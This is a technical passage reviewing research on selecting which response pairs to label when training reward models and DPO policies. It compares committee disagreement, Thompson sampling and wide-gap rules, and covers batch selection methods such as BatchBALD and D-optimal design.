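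Training can also make the heads too similar. To prevent this, Dwaracherla and colleagues penalised each head for moving away from its own random starting weights. The heads still converge on the reward gaps that the labels determine, but elsewhere each head stays close to its random starting function, so their predictions differ.

Dwaracherla and colleagues describe their committee as an *epistemic neural network*, which takes an extra input, the epistemic index $i$, and gives a response the reward $r(x,y\mid i)$. Each value of the index defines a different reward function, so drawing the index at random samples a possible reward model. In their version, the index is a whole number from 1 to 10 that selects a head. More elaborate versions generate the differences between members from a continuous random input, so a single network can represent a very large committee.

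Testing whether the index captures a lack of knowledge requires predicting several labels at once. Suppose half the heads give response A a 95% chance of being preferred and the other half give it 5%. The average is 50%, the same as for a tie. But together the heads give a 90.5% chance that two annotators' labels will match, whereas a single reward model that predicts a tie gives 50%. Dwaracherla and colleagues tested such joint predictions after training on 40,000 labels. The epistemic network predicted individual labels about as well as a single reward model, but predicted groups of labels much better.

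Gleave and Irving suspect that the members of these committees are too similar because they all start from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs few labels because it stays close to what the pretrained model has already learned, but this also limits how different the members can become. For example, if the pretrained features make long summaries look good, every member may confidently prefer a long, inaccurate summary, and a disagreement rule will not select the pair whose label would correct the error. Gleave and Irving propose pretraining several smaller language models separately, which would take much more compute than training extra heads, but they did not test whether it would help.

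### Disagreement compared with random selection

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* used a committee of three small networks, each trained from scratch on its own random resample of the labels, to predict the preferred clip in pairs of one- to two-second videos. The researchers sampled ten times as many pairs as they intended to label, then selected those with the highest variance across the three predictions. For comparison, they ran the same procedure with randomly chosen pairs. Runs used 700 labels each on simulated-robot tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop forward, and about 5,500 each on Atari games, such as Pong and Breakout.

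Selecting pairs by disagreement made learning more efficient on around three quarters of the eight robot tasks and seven games, according to Gleave and Irving, but it did worse than random selection on some of them. Each result averages only three to five runs, so part of the variation may be chance. The researchers who ran the experiments call the variance of three predictions a crude approximation to uncertainty, and say the ideal rule would use the expected value of the information in the answer.

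The conditions in these tests suited selection by disagreement because the labels contained no random noise. The oracle was a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true score and declared a tie when the scores were equal.

Gleave and Irving tested the idea on language models with human labels. They used a public dataset of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, with 92,858 training pairs. At each step they drew 16 pairs at random, selected one with an acquisition function and revealed its label, until they had 4,096 labels. Their reward models had 417 million parameters. They compared random selection with least confidence, the variance of the committee's probabilities, and a rule that selected pairs using the rewards predicted by one randomly chosen committee member. No rule produced significantly more accurate reward models than random selection, either on new Reddit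 summaries or on summaries of news articles.

The cause could have been poor uncertainty estimates, a poor rule for using them, or a dataset in which every pair was about equally informative. To find out, Gleave and Irving trained an oracle model on the full dataset and drew new labels from its predicted probabilities. This gave them the true preference probability for every pair, so they could measure the error in a committee's predictions. The rank correlation between the committee's variance and its error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42. Even the larger committee's variance explained only about 13% of the variation in the error. Bootstrapping made no significant difference.

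The committee's average predictions were nonetheless well calibrated. Among pairs with a predicted probability of 70%, for example, the prediction was right about 70% of the time. Good calibration therefore does not show that a committee can distinguish a lack of knowledge from noise.

Weak uncertainty estimates probably explain much of the failure, but the test also made it hard to detect an advantage for any selection rule. A reward model of the same size trained on the full dataset agreed with the human labellers on only 62% of test pairs, where guessing would give 50%, so any advantage had to appear within that narrow range over five runs. The rules were also limited to existing pairs of summaries, and Gleave and Irving point out that newly generated pairs might have been more informative.

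### Seeking information or seeking the best response

Dwaracherla and colleagues gave their acquisition functions far more pairs to choose from. In each round, they took 32 prompts from Anthropic's public helpfulness dataset and had Gemini Nano write 100 responses to each. The acquisition function selected two responses per prompt, for a total of 32 labels. They then updated the reward model on a store of the most recent 3,200 labels. They did not update Gemini Nano itself, whereas a 2026 system covered in a later section also updates the language model.

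The oracle was a reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro. It sampled each label from Bradley–Terry probabilities, so the labels were noisy. Two labels for the same pair would agree only about 62% of the time, the rate expected if every pair had a preference split of roughly 74 to 26.

Two of the rules in the experiment did not use a committee. *Passive exploration* picked two responses at random. *Boltzmann exploration* scored all 100 responses with a single reward model and drew two, with probabilities that rose exponentially with the predicted reward. It worked best at settings that nearly always selected the highest-scoring responses.

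*Infomax* uses the committee to find the most informative pair for each prompt:

1. Draw an epistemic index 30 times, and score all 100 responses with the corresponding heads.
2. For each of the 4,950 possible pairs, convert each head's reward gap into a preference probability.
3. Select the pair whose probabilities have the largest variance.

*Double Thompson sampling* uses the same committee to find responses that might be the best:

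1. Draw a head at random and take the response it scores highest.
2. Draw another head and take its highest-scoring response.
3. If the two responses are the same, repeat the second draw, up to 30 times. If they still match, choose the second response at random.

A small example shows how the two rules diverge. Suppose the language model has written four responses and the committee has three heads, which predict these rewards:

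| Response | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| C | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Infomax selects C and D because their variance is higher, at 0.109 compared with 0.047 for A and B. The reward gaps for C and D are −2, +1 and +2, as in pair 2 of the earlier example, while those for A and B are +1, −1 and +1. Double Thompson sampling selects A and B, because heads 1 and 3 score A highest and head 2 scores B highest. Labelling C and D would reveal more about the reward model, but only about two responses that every head already scores well below the others, whereas labelling A and B would help to decide which response to give the user.

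To measure the results, Dwaracherla and colleagues had Gemini Nano write 100 responses to each of 2,048 new prompts and let the trained reward model pick the best. They used the oracle's probabilities to calculate a win rate against a single ordinary response from Gemini Nano. Infomax did very well in the early rounds but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling, which gave the highest win rate of the four rules. Double Thompson sampling needed roughly a tenth as many labels to match the win rate that passive exploration reached with 30,000.

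Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that infomax fell behind because it used labels to gain information that did not help identify good responses. This fits their measure of success, a win rate that depended on choosing the best of 100 responses, so the order of the poor ones did not matter. Gleave and Irving measured accuracy over all pairs in a test set, so putting two poor summaries in the wrong order counted as much as any other error.

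Boltzmann exploration also looks for good responses, but it needed many more labels than double Thompson sampling, so looking for good responses was not enough by itself. Dwaracherla and colleagues tracked the predictions for two responses to one prompt over 40,000 labels. The oracle preferred the first response 57.5% of the time. The single reward model used for Boltzmann exploration ended up favouring the second. The committee's average also favoured the second at times, but its confidence interval always included the possibility that the first was better, and the average eventually shifted to favour the first.

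The success of double Thompson sampling weakens the argument that shared pretraining makes committees useless, since all ten heads used the same frozen model. The heads may still have shared many errors, as long as they disagreed about which responses were best. But the experiment used only one language model and one simulated oracle, which also judged the final responses. The oracle agreed with human judgments on about 75% of held-out comparisons. In a 2026 benchmark covered in the next section, infomax and double Thompson sampling both did badly.

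### Newer tests of reward uncertainty

*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison by researchers at ETH Zurich, tests the uncertainty estimates directly, without using them to select labels. It covers four ways of making them:

- An ensemble of small heads on a frozen language model, similar to the one in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*.
- An ensemble of LoRA adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights added throughout a frozen model. Each adapter changes the model's internal processing, so members can differ more than heads that receive the same embedding.
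- Dropout in a policy trained with DPO. Randomly switching off parts of the input to the final layer changes the implicit rewards, and each random pattern acts as one member.
- A Bayesian linear head, which calculates the reward as a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding and keeps a distribution over the weights. Its uncertainty is high for responses whose embeddings differ from those of earlier responses in ways that the labelled pairs did not cover.

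Each method gives every response a reward and an interval around it. The researchers counted a prediction as confident if the intervals of the two responses did not overlap. Their main score rises with the share of confident correct predictions and falls with the share of confident wrong ones.

Calculating an interval for each response can overstate disagreement. Two heads can predict the same reward gap for every pair while one scores every response five points higher than the other. The spread in their rewards is then large, even though they agree on every preference. The researchers prevented this by keeping the ensembles' rewards centred near zero, a step they say developers often overlook. Infomax does not have this problem because it compares the members' preference probabilities, which stay the same when a constant is added to all of a member's rewards.

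The researchers trained each method on three public preference datasets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs, and tested it on a separate benchmark. The Bayesian linear head had the highest score in most settings, but the ensemble of small heads scored higher when trained on the smallest dataset. The size of the starting model and its earlier training mattered more than the method. Methods that used a frozen model did much better when that model had already been trained to predict preferences. When they started from a general-purpose language model, they did worse than LoRA adapters and dropout, which can both adapt the model's internal features to the task.

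This suggests that earlier studies, most of which started from general-purpose models, may have underestimated what a committee that needs little compute can do. But the specialised starting models had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs. This earlier training is an advantage for ordinary questions about helpfulness, where a developer can download such a model. It may help less when the new labels concern something those pairs did not cover, such as specialist chemistry.

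All four methods also had small calibration errors. The error for the intervals counts only cases where the true preference probability falls outside the predicted bounds, so a method could have zero error by always giving bounds of 0 and 1. The main score corrects for this by crediting only intervals narrow enough to separate the two responses. On that score, the gains shrank as models got larger, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. Overconfidence is particularly harmful to a disagreement rule when the models share it. If all three models in the earlier example make the same mistake about pair 3, their predictions agree, and the pair gets a score of zero even though it has the most to correct.

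## Selecting pairs with a large predicted quality gap

In the three-pair example, neither least-confidence selection nor committee disagreement would send pair 3 to the oracle, because all three reward models predict that response A is better by 3. A third type of acquisition function puts this pair first because it uses the same reward gap as least-confidence selection but selects the pairs with the largest gaps instead of the smallest.

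Labelling a pair can be worthwhile even when the model already predicts which response is better. One argument is that the model may be confidently wrong, in which case the label corrects a serious error. Another is that even when the model is right, a clear contrast between a good response and a poor one is useful for training a policy.

### Wide gaps in implicit reward

Muldrew and colleagues proposed this rule for DPO under the name *active preference learning* (APL). The score of a pair is the absolute gap between its two implicit rewards:

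$$s(x,y_1,y_2)=\big|\hat r_\theta(x,y_1)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_2)\big|.$$

They also tried a hybrid that first filters prompts by predictive entropy, because they expected the policy's preferences to be wrong more often where its responses vary more. The hybrid samples four or eight times as many prompts as the plain rule and keeps those with the highest entropy. The policy then generates a response pair for each remaining prompt, and the rule selects the pairs with the widest gaps. Estimating entropy requires extra responses to every sampled prompt, so the policy must generate many more responses than under the plain rule.

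These are the earlier experiments on film reviews and Reddit summaries. They used language models with 774 and 805 million parameters and added 128 labels each round. GPT-4 labelled the pairs and also judged the trained policies on 1,024 test prompts. The table gives average win rates against the starting model for reviews and against human-written summaries for Reddit posts.

| Task | Labels | Random | Widest gap | Entropy, then widest gap |
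|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 128 | 67% | 68% | 68% |
| Reviews | 256 | 76% | 82% | 81% |
| Reviews | 512 | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Reviews | 768 | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| Summaries | 128 | 51% | 52% | 53% |
| Summaries | 256 | 55% | 56% | 55% |
| Summaries | 384 | 55% | 58% | 59% |
| Summaries | 512 | 56% | 60% | 59% |

The standard errors are 1.2 percentage points or less. The rules perform similarly at 128 labels because every implicit reward is zero in the first round. On reviews, the advantage of choosing wide gaps peaks at six points and then narrows as all the policies approach the maximum. On summaries, the advantage reaches four points at the end. The hybrid helps on the larger review datasets but not consistently on summaries, and Muldrew and colleagues recommend the plain rule.

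The widest-gap rule saves a modest number of labels. On the review task, it performed almost as well with 512 labels as random selection did with 768. Both language models are small by current standards. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), covered in a later section, retests a similar two-stage rule on newer models.

### Does the rule find confident mistakes?

Muldrew and colleagues justify the rule by the size of the corrections it should produce. For one labelled pair, the DPO gradient is

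$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L=-\beta\,\omega\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big],\qquad \omega=\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big).$$

As in reward model training, the weight $\omega$ is the policy's probability for the opposite verdict, so a gap of 3 again gives 0.953 or 0.047. Muldrew and colleagues compared the policy's predictions with GPT-4's verdicts. The widest-gap rule selected many pairs that the policy had ranked wrongly with high confidence, whereas random selection produced a fairly even spread of predictions.

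But a rule that looks for confidence also selects pairs that the policy has confidently put in the right order, and their labels have almost no weight. Muldrew and colleagues do not calculate how the two kinds balance out. The calculation that follows is not theirs, but it needs only the formula for $\omega$. Suppose every selected pair has a gap of 3, and the oracle agrees with the policy on a share $a$ of them. The average weight is then

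$$0.047\,a+0.953\,(1-a)\approx 0.953-0.905\,a.$$

A tied pair always has a weight of 0.5. Wide-gap pairs have a larger average weight only if $a$ is below one half, meaning the policy is wrong more often than right. The same cutoff applies to a gap of any size.

The average weight understates the value of occasional large corrections. When training takes one small gradient step on a pair, the loss on that pair falls roughly in proportion to the square of the gradient's length. If the policy is right on a fraction $a$ of pairs, the average squared weight is $0.907-0.905\,a$ for a gap of 3, compared with 0.25 for a tie. By this measure, wide-gap pairs are better than ties when the policy is right less than about 73% of the time. In the DPO experiment by Yang and colleagues, the implicit rewards agreed with the oracle on only 61–63% of the pairs with the largest gaps, which would be low enough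 to favour those pairs if their gaps were around 3. If the policy's confidence were justified, it would be right about 95% of the time at a gap of 3, and labels on these pairs would produce much smaller corrections than labels on ties.

The length of the gradient also depends on the difference in square brackets. When two responses are nearly identical, its terms almost cancel, so even a large weight produces a small gradient. Near-duplicates also have nearly equal implicit rewards, so the widest-gap rule avoids them. Avoiding them could compensate for the smaller average weight, but Muldrew and colleagues did not measure this effect.

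The paper's main experiments also complicate the gradient argument because they reset the policy after each round. Every pair therefore begins retraining with a weight of 0.5, however wide its gap was when the rule selected it, and can produce a large correction only if the policy makes the same mistake again during retraining. A later section describes a variant that updates the policy without resetting it, and the argument fits that variant better than it fits the results in the table.

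Once the labels are known, a developer can pick out the model's confident mistakes directly. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, rank labelled pairs by the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, and keep the pairs with the lowest values. The gap is signed, so although they describe this as selecting small gaps, a pair with a gap of −3, on which the model is confidently wrong, ranks ahead of a tie and far ahead of a pair with a gap of +3. Training on only the selected pairs, about 10% of the data, gave better results than training on the full dataset in more than two thirds of their comparisons. The method reduces training time but not the number of labels needed, because −3 and +3 can't be told apart until a pair is labelled.

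### The Delta Learning Hypothesis

Another argument for choosing these pairs is that contrast is useful in itself, whether or not the model is wrong. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a policy can learn from the difference in quality between two responses, the *delta*, even when neither is better than what the policy already writes. It focuses on cases where fine-tuning the policy to imitate the preferred response would make it worse or, at best, leave it unchanged, but training it to prefer that response to a weaker one makes its own responses better than both.

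The simplest test measured the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 headings on average. After fine-tuning on responses with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs in which a response with three headings was preferred to one with two, it wrote 81.1 and made nearly every word a heading. Reversing the preference reduced the number to 1.1, and pairs with three headings in each response had almost no effect.

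The policy had learned that more headings were better, but the pairs didn't indicate how many were too many. The same could happen with any feature that consistently separates preferred responses from rejected ones. For example, if the preferred responses are usually longer, the policy may learn to write longer answers as well as, or instead of, better ones.

Geng and colleagues also tried the idea on a full training recipe. The developers of Tülu 3, a family of openly documented chat models, had GPT-4o score responses from many strong models, which cost about 10,000 dollars. Geng and colleagues instead used responses from two small Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and always labelled the larger model's response as preferred. The policy's average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, while training on the original Tülu 3 data gave 63.0. GPT-4o's judgments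 matched the labelling rule in only 80.5% of cases, so learning from a quality gap does not require every label to be right.

"The Delta Learning Hypothesis" proves, for logistic regression, that a student model can improve by learning from the difference between two weaker teachers. Each model is a direction in a high-dimensional space, and its accuracy depends on the angle between its direction and the correct one. Suppose the student's direction has a cosine of 0.8 with the correct direction, for an accuracy of about 80%, and the two teachers have cosines of 0.3 and 0.1, for accuracies of about 60% and 53%. Imitating either teacher could make the student worse. But subtracting the weaker teacher's direction from the stronger teacher's leaves a component of $0.3-0.1=0.2$ along the correct direction, which moves the student toward it. The rest of the difference is error, but in a high-dimensional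 space it is usually almost perpendicular to the student's own errors, so it rarely reinforces them. The student improves with high probability if training stops before it learns too much of the teachers' errors.

### How wide the gap should be

To test how much the size of the delta matters, Geng and colleagues made 21 datasets by pairing seven Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes, and had GPT-4o score the responses from 1 to 5. Policies improved as the average delta increased to about 0.55 points, but wider deltas brought no further gain. Two datasets, which paired preferred responses from the largest model (72 billion parameters) with rejected ones from the 32-billion or 14-billion model, made the policy worse. Geng and colleagues suspect that both responses were much better than the policy's own, so training the policy away from the rejected ones taught it to avoid good behaviour.

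*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) reports a similar limit for responses to the same prompt. The researchers sampled 200 responses per prompt and compared pairs from different parts of the reward distribution. In most cases, the best pairs combined a response two standard deviations above the mean reward with a response two standard deviations below it. These pairs did better than pairs of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses. Pairs with small gaps did poorly, even when both responses scored well.

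*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues instead that contrast helps mainly because wide-gap pairs tend to have better preferred responses, whose quality limits what DPO can achieve. On this account, making the rejected response even worse soon stops helping. That agrees with the plateau found by Geng and colleagues, but not with their finding that a policy can improve on responses weaker than its own. They did find that gains were smaller when the preferred response came from a model much weaker than the policy, and levelled off once that model was about as strong as the policy.

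Wide gaps should also make the labels more reliable. *REAL* (2024) measures how similar two responses are from their embeddings, and finds that very similar pairs are more prone to label noise and that dissimilar pairs train better policies. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, address the way noise shrinks a model's learned parameters. Contradictory labels, for example, pull the predicted gaps towards zero. To counter this, they select pairs with wide gaps, judged by an external reward model and the implicit rewards together.

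*Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) also supports choosing pairs with wide gaps. It proves that training on more of these pairs speeds up convergence when the policy's probabilities already favour the better response. Muldrew and colleagues preferred wide gaps because they hoped these would reveal pairs the policy had got wrong, and the theorem does not support that reason.

### Predicting the gap before paying for the label

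An active learner has to estimate the difference in quality before the oracle sees the pair. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, built a system that does this and used it to compare several acquisition functions. It processes prompts in batches of 64:

1. Thirty language models from 12 families, with between 0.5 billion and 671 billion parameters, each write a response to every prompt.
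2. A committee of 20 small heads on a frozen reward model scores the responses. The mean of the heads' scores, plus or minus one or two standard deviations, gives an interval for each response.
3. The acquisition function selects two of the 30 responses to each prompt.
4. The oracle, a language model called Qwen 3 235B, rates both responses from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. The response with the higher average is the preferred one.
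5. The heads train on the labels collected so far, and the next batch begins.

Each prompt gets one label, so the acquisition functions differ only in which responses they pair. None of the responses come from the policy, which is trained only after the dataset is complete.

Melikidze and colleagues introduced two rules for selecting pairs with wide gaps. *Double reverse Thompson sampling* (DRTS) draws a random reward for each response from within its interval and takes the response with the highest reward. It then draws again and takes the response with the lowest. If both draws produce the same response, DRTS repeats the second draw. *DeltaUCB*, named after the upper confidence bound, selects the pair with the largest gap between the top of one response's interval and the bottom of the other's, without any random draws.

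In the earlier example with four responses and three heads, the interval within one standard deviation of the mean is 4.2 to 5.1 for A, 3.9 to 4.8 for B, −0.6 to 1.3 for C and −0.8 to 0.8 for D. DeltaUCB selects A and D. DRTS most often selects the same two, but sometimes draws B as the best response or C as the worst. Infomax selected C and D, and double Thompson sampling selected A and B.

### Results from ActiveUltraFeedback

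Melikidze and colleagues used each rule to build a dataset from about 60,000 prompts. On each dataset, they trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The policy's gain is its average improvement over the starting model on four benchmarks, and the reward model's gain is its improvement on RewardBench 2, a test for reward models. Both gains are on a scale from 0 to 1. DeltaQwen is a fixed rule based on the work of Geng and colleagues. It always labels a response from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model as preferred over one from the 0.6-billion-parameter model, without using the oracle.

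| Rule | Mean rating, preferred | Mean rating, rejected | Policy gain | Reward model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.5 | 3.6 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Infomax | 3.7 | 3.2 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.9 | 4.6 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| DRTS | 4.8 | 2.0 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.7 | 2.1 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| DeltaQwen | 4.5 | 2.9 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.008 for policies and 0.02 for reward models as significant. By that standard, DRTS and DeltaUCB are clearly better than random selection for training a policy, but don't differ significantly from each other. Infomax's lead over random selection for reward models is just under the 0.02 threshold. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DRTS or DeltaUCB did better than those trained on 60,000 randomly selected pairs.

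The margins in the table are probably somewhat too large. Melikidze and colleagues tuned the committee's settings for each active rule by benchmark score, separately for policies and reward models, whereas random selection has no committee to tune. When they repeated the experiment with five random seeds, DRTS gave average gains of +0.114 for policies and +0.277 for reward models, and DeltaUCB gave +0.101 and +0.282. The advantage for policies remains large, but the reward model gains are about the same as random selection's +0.278. The repeats may not have used the settings tuned for reward models, so the evidence on reward models is unclear.

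AlpacaEval 2 accounts for much of the average policy gain because its scores changed far more than those of the other benchmarks. Without it, the average gain is about 0.083 for DRTS, 0.067 for DeltaUCB and 0.036 for random selection. The wide-gap rules still outperform random selection on average across mathematics, instruction following and truthfulness.

A language model supplied all the labels, and AlpacaEval 2 also uses a language model as its judge, so part of the gain could come from preferences the two models share. The labelling model agreed with human judgments on 62.7% of AlpacaEval comparisons. Its scoring method was also designed to avoid random variation, whereas human annotators are inconsistent, especially when two responses are close in quality. Choosing pairs with wide gaps might therefore help even more with human labels, but Melikidze and colleagues did not test this.

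The advantage also depends on the training algorithm. With SimPO, an alternative to DPO that needs no reference model, random selection gained +0.166, DRTS +0.181 and DeltaUCB +0.175. These differences are no larger than the standard deviation between repeated SimPO runs. With IPO, another alternative to DPO, DRTS gained clearly more than random selection (+0.158 compared with +0.123), but DeltaUCB did not (+0.126). Both wide-gap rules still reached their best scores with fewer labels than random selection.

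They also need a pool of responses that differ widely in quality. When the responses came from only the 15 largest models, the policy gain with DRTS fell from +0.112 to +0.017. A pool from the five largest and five smallest models gave +0.090. In APL the current policy writes both responses, which probably rules out gaps as wide as those between a model with 671 billion parameters and one with 0.5 billion. Generating 30 responses for every label also takes a lot of computation, so the method makes most sense when labels are expensive.

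### Why a reward model and a policy need different pairs

Double Thompson sampling was the best rule in the experiment by Dwaracherla and colleagues, but that experiment only required the reward model to identify the best response to each prompt. RewardBench 2 covers a wider range of responses, and training a reward model almost entirely on strong responses gives it few examples of bad ones.

A reward model must rank responses it has not seen, so it benefits from pairs that cover many kinds of response, including poor ones. Infomax mostly selected responses from small, older models, whose quality varied unpredictably. Learning which of two mediocre responses is better can improve a reward model, and infomax did at least as well as random selection on RewardBench 2. It barely improved the policy, perhaps because an 8-billion-parameter policy seldom writes responses that poor.

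DPO trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs, making the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. Double Thompson sampling found excellent preferred responses, with a mean rating of 4.9, but paired them with responses rated 4.6. The label on such a pair shows which response is slightly better, but training on it also teaches the policy to avoid a response that was almost as good. Pairing the same excellent response with one rated 2.0 teaches the policy to avoid real faults.

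DeltaQwen shows that pairs that work well for training a policy can work poorly for training a reward model. It gave the largest policy gain in the table but by far the smallest reward model gain. A reward model can fit these pairs by learning to recognise the larger Qwen model's style, which would not help it rank responses from other models. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor reward model result to a lack of diversity. The policy can still benefit from a single consistent contrast because training only has to shift it towards better responses.

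### Near-ties and wide gaps

This difference between reward models and policies cannot fully explain the conflicting results on near-ties and wide gaps, because Yang and colleagues trained policies with DPO and got the best results from the pairs with the smallest gaps.

Part of the explanation is that the studies measured different gaps. Yang and colleagues used the policy's implicit rewards, which reflect what the policy has learned so far. Melikidze and colleagues estimated the difference in quality using a reward model already trained on many preference labels. A pair can have a small implicit reward gap but a large quality gap, for example if the policy hasn't yet learned that a working program is better than a broken one.

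*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) combines the two measures by comparing the current implicit gap with a target gap from an external reward model. If the target is 3 and the implicit gap is 0.1, the policy still has much to learn from the pair. If both are 3, it has already learned the preference. If the target is 0.1, there is little to learn. On this view, the findings for small implicit gaps and large quality gaps are compatible. However, a developer can only use the combined score to choose which pairs to label if a good enough reward model already exists, which is least likely for specialist material.

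APL's results remain hard to reconcile with those of Yang and colleagues. Both studies ranked pairs by implicit gap and trained with DPO, but choosing the widest gaps did better than random selection in APL and worse in Yang and colleagues' study. If the stage of training is responsible, as suggested earlier, the reason may be that a wide gap early in training is weak evidence that the policy has learned the oracle's preference. The APL policies had learned from a few hundred labels at most. Yang and colleagues' policy was more fully trained, so labels for its widest-gap pairs were more likely to be redundant.

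The two studies also differed in model size, task, oracle and number of labels, and neither varied the stage of training while keeping everything else fixed. Muldrew and colleagues compared choosing the pairs with the widest gaps with random and entropy-based selection, but never tested the pairs with the smallest gaps, so near-ties might have done just as well in their experiments.

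## Choosing many pairs at once

The acquisition functions described so far score each response pair on its own. But developers seldom buy labels one at a time, because annotators work in parallel and retraining a language model after every label would take too long. They usually select an *acquisition batch* of a hundred pairs or more and retrain once the oracle has labelled all of it. The highest-scoring pairs tend to resemble one another, so if developers fill a batch with them, much of the information in the labels is redundant.

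### Near-duplicates in a batch

A pair's high score reflects disagreement between the reward models when it is scored. If they disagree about whether a summary should include exact figures, every pair whose ranking depends on this question scores highly. Labelling one of these pairs would reduce the disagreement, but the others in the batch keep the scores they had before that label arrived.

In the three-pair example, the committee picked pair 2, for which the three models predict gaps of −2, +1 and +2. Suppose the pool also contains pair 2b, which is pair 2 with a few words changed and has the same predicted gaps, and pair 4, which has predicted gaps of 0, +2 and −2. The developer can label two pairs and has already chosen pair 2.

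| Second pair | Mutual information on its own (bits) | Information added after pair 2 (bits) | Total for the batch (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2b | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.66 |

Ranking the pairs separately puts pair 2b ahead of pair 4. But pairs 2 and 2b both mostly separate model 1 from the other two. Pair 4 separates model 2 from model 3, so labelling pair 2 first barely reduces the value of its label. Labelling pair 2b as well still adds some information, because verdicts are noisy and a second one partly checks the first.

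### BatchBALD

Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, extended the BALD score from one item to a set. With a committee of $K$ models and a batch of $b$ pairs, the score is the mutual information between all the labels together and the identity of the right model:

$$I=H(y_1,\dots,y_b)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{b}H(p_{k,i}).$$

Here $p_{k,i}$ is the probability under model $k$ that response A is preferred in pair $i$. The second term is a sum over pairs because the labels are independent once the model is known. The first term is the joint entropy of the labels, which is smaller when the labels are correlated. Adding up separate BALD scores counts the information that correlated labels share more than once.

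Checking every possible batch would take far too long, so Kirsch and colleagues start with the best single pair and repeatedly add whichever pair raises the joint score most. Adding a pair to a batch never raises the score more than adding it to only part of that batch would, so this greedy method captures at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the information in the best possible batch. The guarantee applies to the models' own estimate of information, which can be wrong if they share the same overconfidence.

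Kirsch and colleagues tested both methods on images. In one experiment, they made three slightly different copies of every handwritten digit in a standard dataset and selected ten images at a time. Choosing the images with the highest BALD scores did worse than choosing at random, but BatchBALD did not have this problem. On the original dataset, the median run needed 200 labels to reach 95% accuracy with BatchBALD and 250 with BALD. On a harder set of letters and digits, BALD did no better than random selection, even with batches of five.

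The exact joint entropy is a sum over every possible combination of verdicts. Ten pairs have 1,024 combinations, and 300 pairs have more than $10^{90}$. Kirsch and colleagues sampled 10,000 combinations instead, and *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov, 2023) introduced a faster approximation for large batches. Even with faster computation, the size of the committee limits the score, because labels can provide at most $\log_2 10$, or 3.3 bits, of information about which of ten models is right. A few dozen well-chosen pairs can come close to that limit, after which the score hardly distinguishes between the remaining pairs.

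### Fisher information and D-optimal design

An older solution to the batch problem comes from the statistics of experimental design and needs no committee. Like Zhao and Jun, it assumes a linear model, in which a pair's reward gap is $\theta^\top z$ for some unknown weights $\theta$. Here $z=\phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_2)$ is the difference between the two responses' features, which come from a language model. Liu and colleagues report 4,096 features for the 7-billion-parameter Llama and Mistral models. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model is then logistic regression on $z$.

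To see how much a label reveals about $\theta$, take the second derivative of its log-likelihood. It is $-p(1-p)\,zz^\top$ whichever response wins, where $p=\sigma(\theta^\top z)$. Adding up the contributions of all the labelled pairs, with the sign reversed, gives the *Fisher information matrix*:

$$M=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,z_iz_i^\top.$$

With many labels, the inverse of $M$ approximates the covariance of the estimated weights. The factor $p(1-p)$ is the variance of the verdict, which is 0.25 when the two responses have equal scores and 0.045 when their scores differ by 3. The matrix $zz^\top$ represents the size and direction of the difference between the two responses.

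The total information in a pair, summed over all directions, is $p(1-p)|z|^2$. A predicted tie between similar responses, with $|z|^2=0.2$, gives $0.25\times0.2=0.05$. A comparison with a predicted preference of 0.953 between very different responses, with $|z|^2=4$, gives about 0.18, more than three times as much. Least-confidence selection uses only $p(1-p)$, so it tends to choose pairs of nearly identical responses, for which $|z|^2$ is close to zero.

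Pairs with very wide reward gaps are also less informative. As two responses move further apart along a fixed direction, $|z|^2$ grows but $p(1-p)$ eventually shrinks faster. The product peaks at a gap of about 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time. This agrees with the advice in *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) to cover a wide range of feature differences while keeping reward differences moderate.

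Total information still ignores redundancy, since two copies of a pair have twice the total of one. *D-optimal design* therefore picks the batch that maximises the determinant of $M$. The larger the determinant, the smaller the volume of the confidence region around the estimated weights. Adding one pair changes it as follows:

$$\det\!\big(M+p(1-p)zz^\top\big)=\det(M)\,\big(1+p(1-p)\,z^\top M^{-1}z\big).$$

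The quantity $z^\top M^{-1}z$ measures how uncertain the reward gap still is. A greedy designer picks the pair with the largest $p(1-p)\,z^\top M^{-1}z$, updates $M$ and picks again. The update uses only the features and the predicted probability, so the designer can account for how labelling a pair will reduce uncertainty before anyone labels it.

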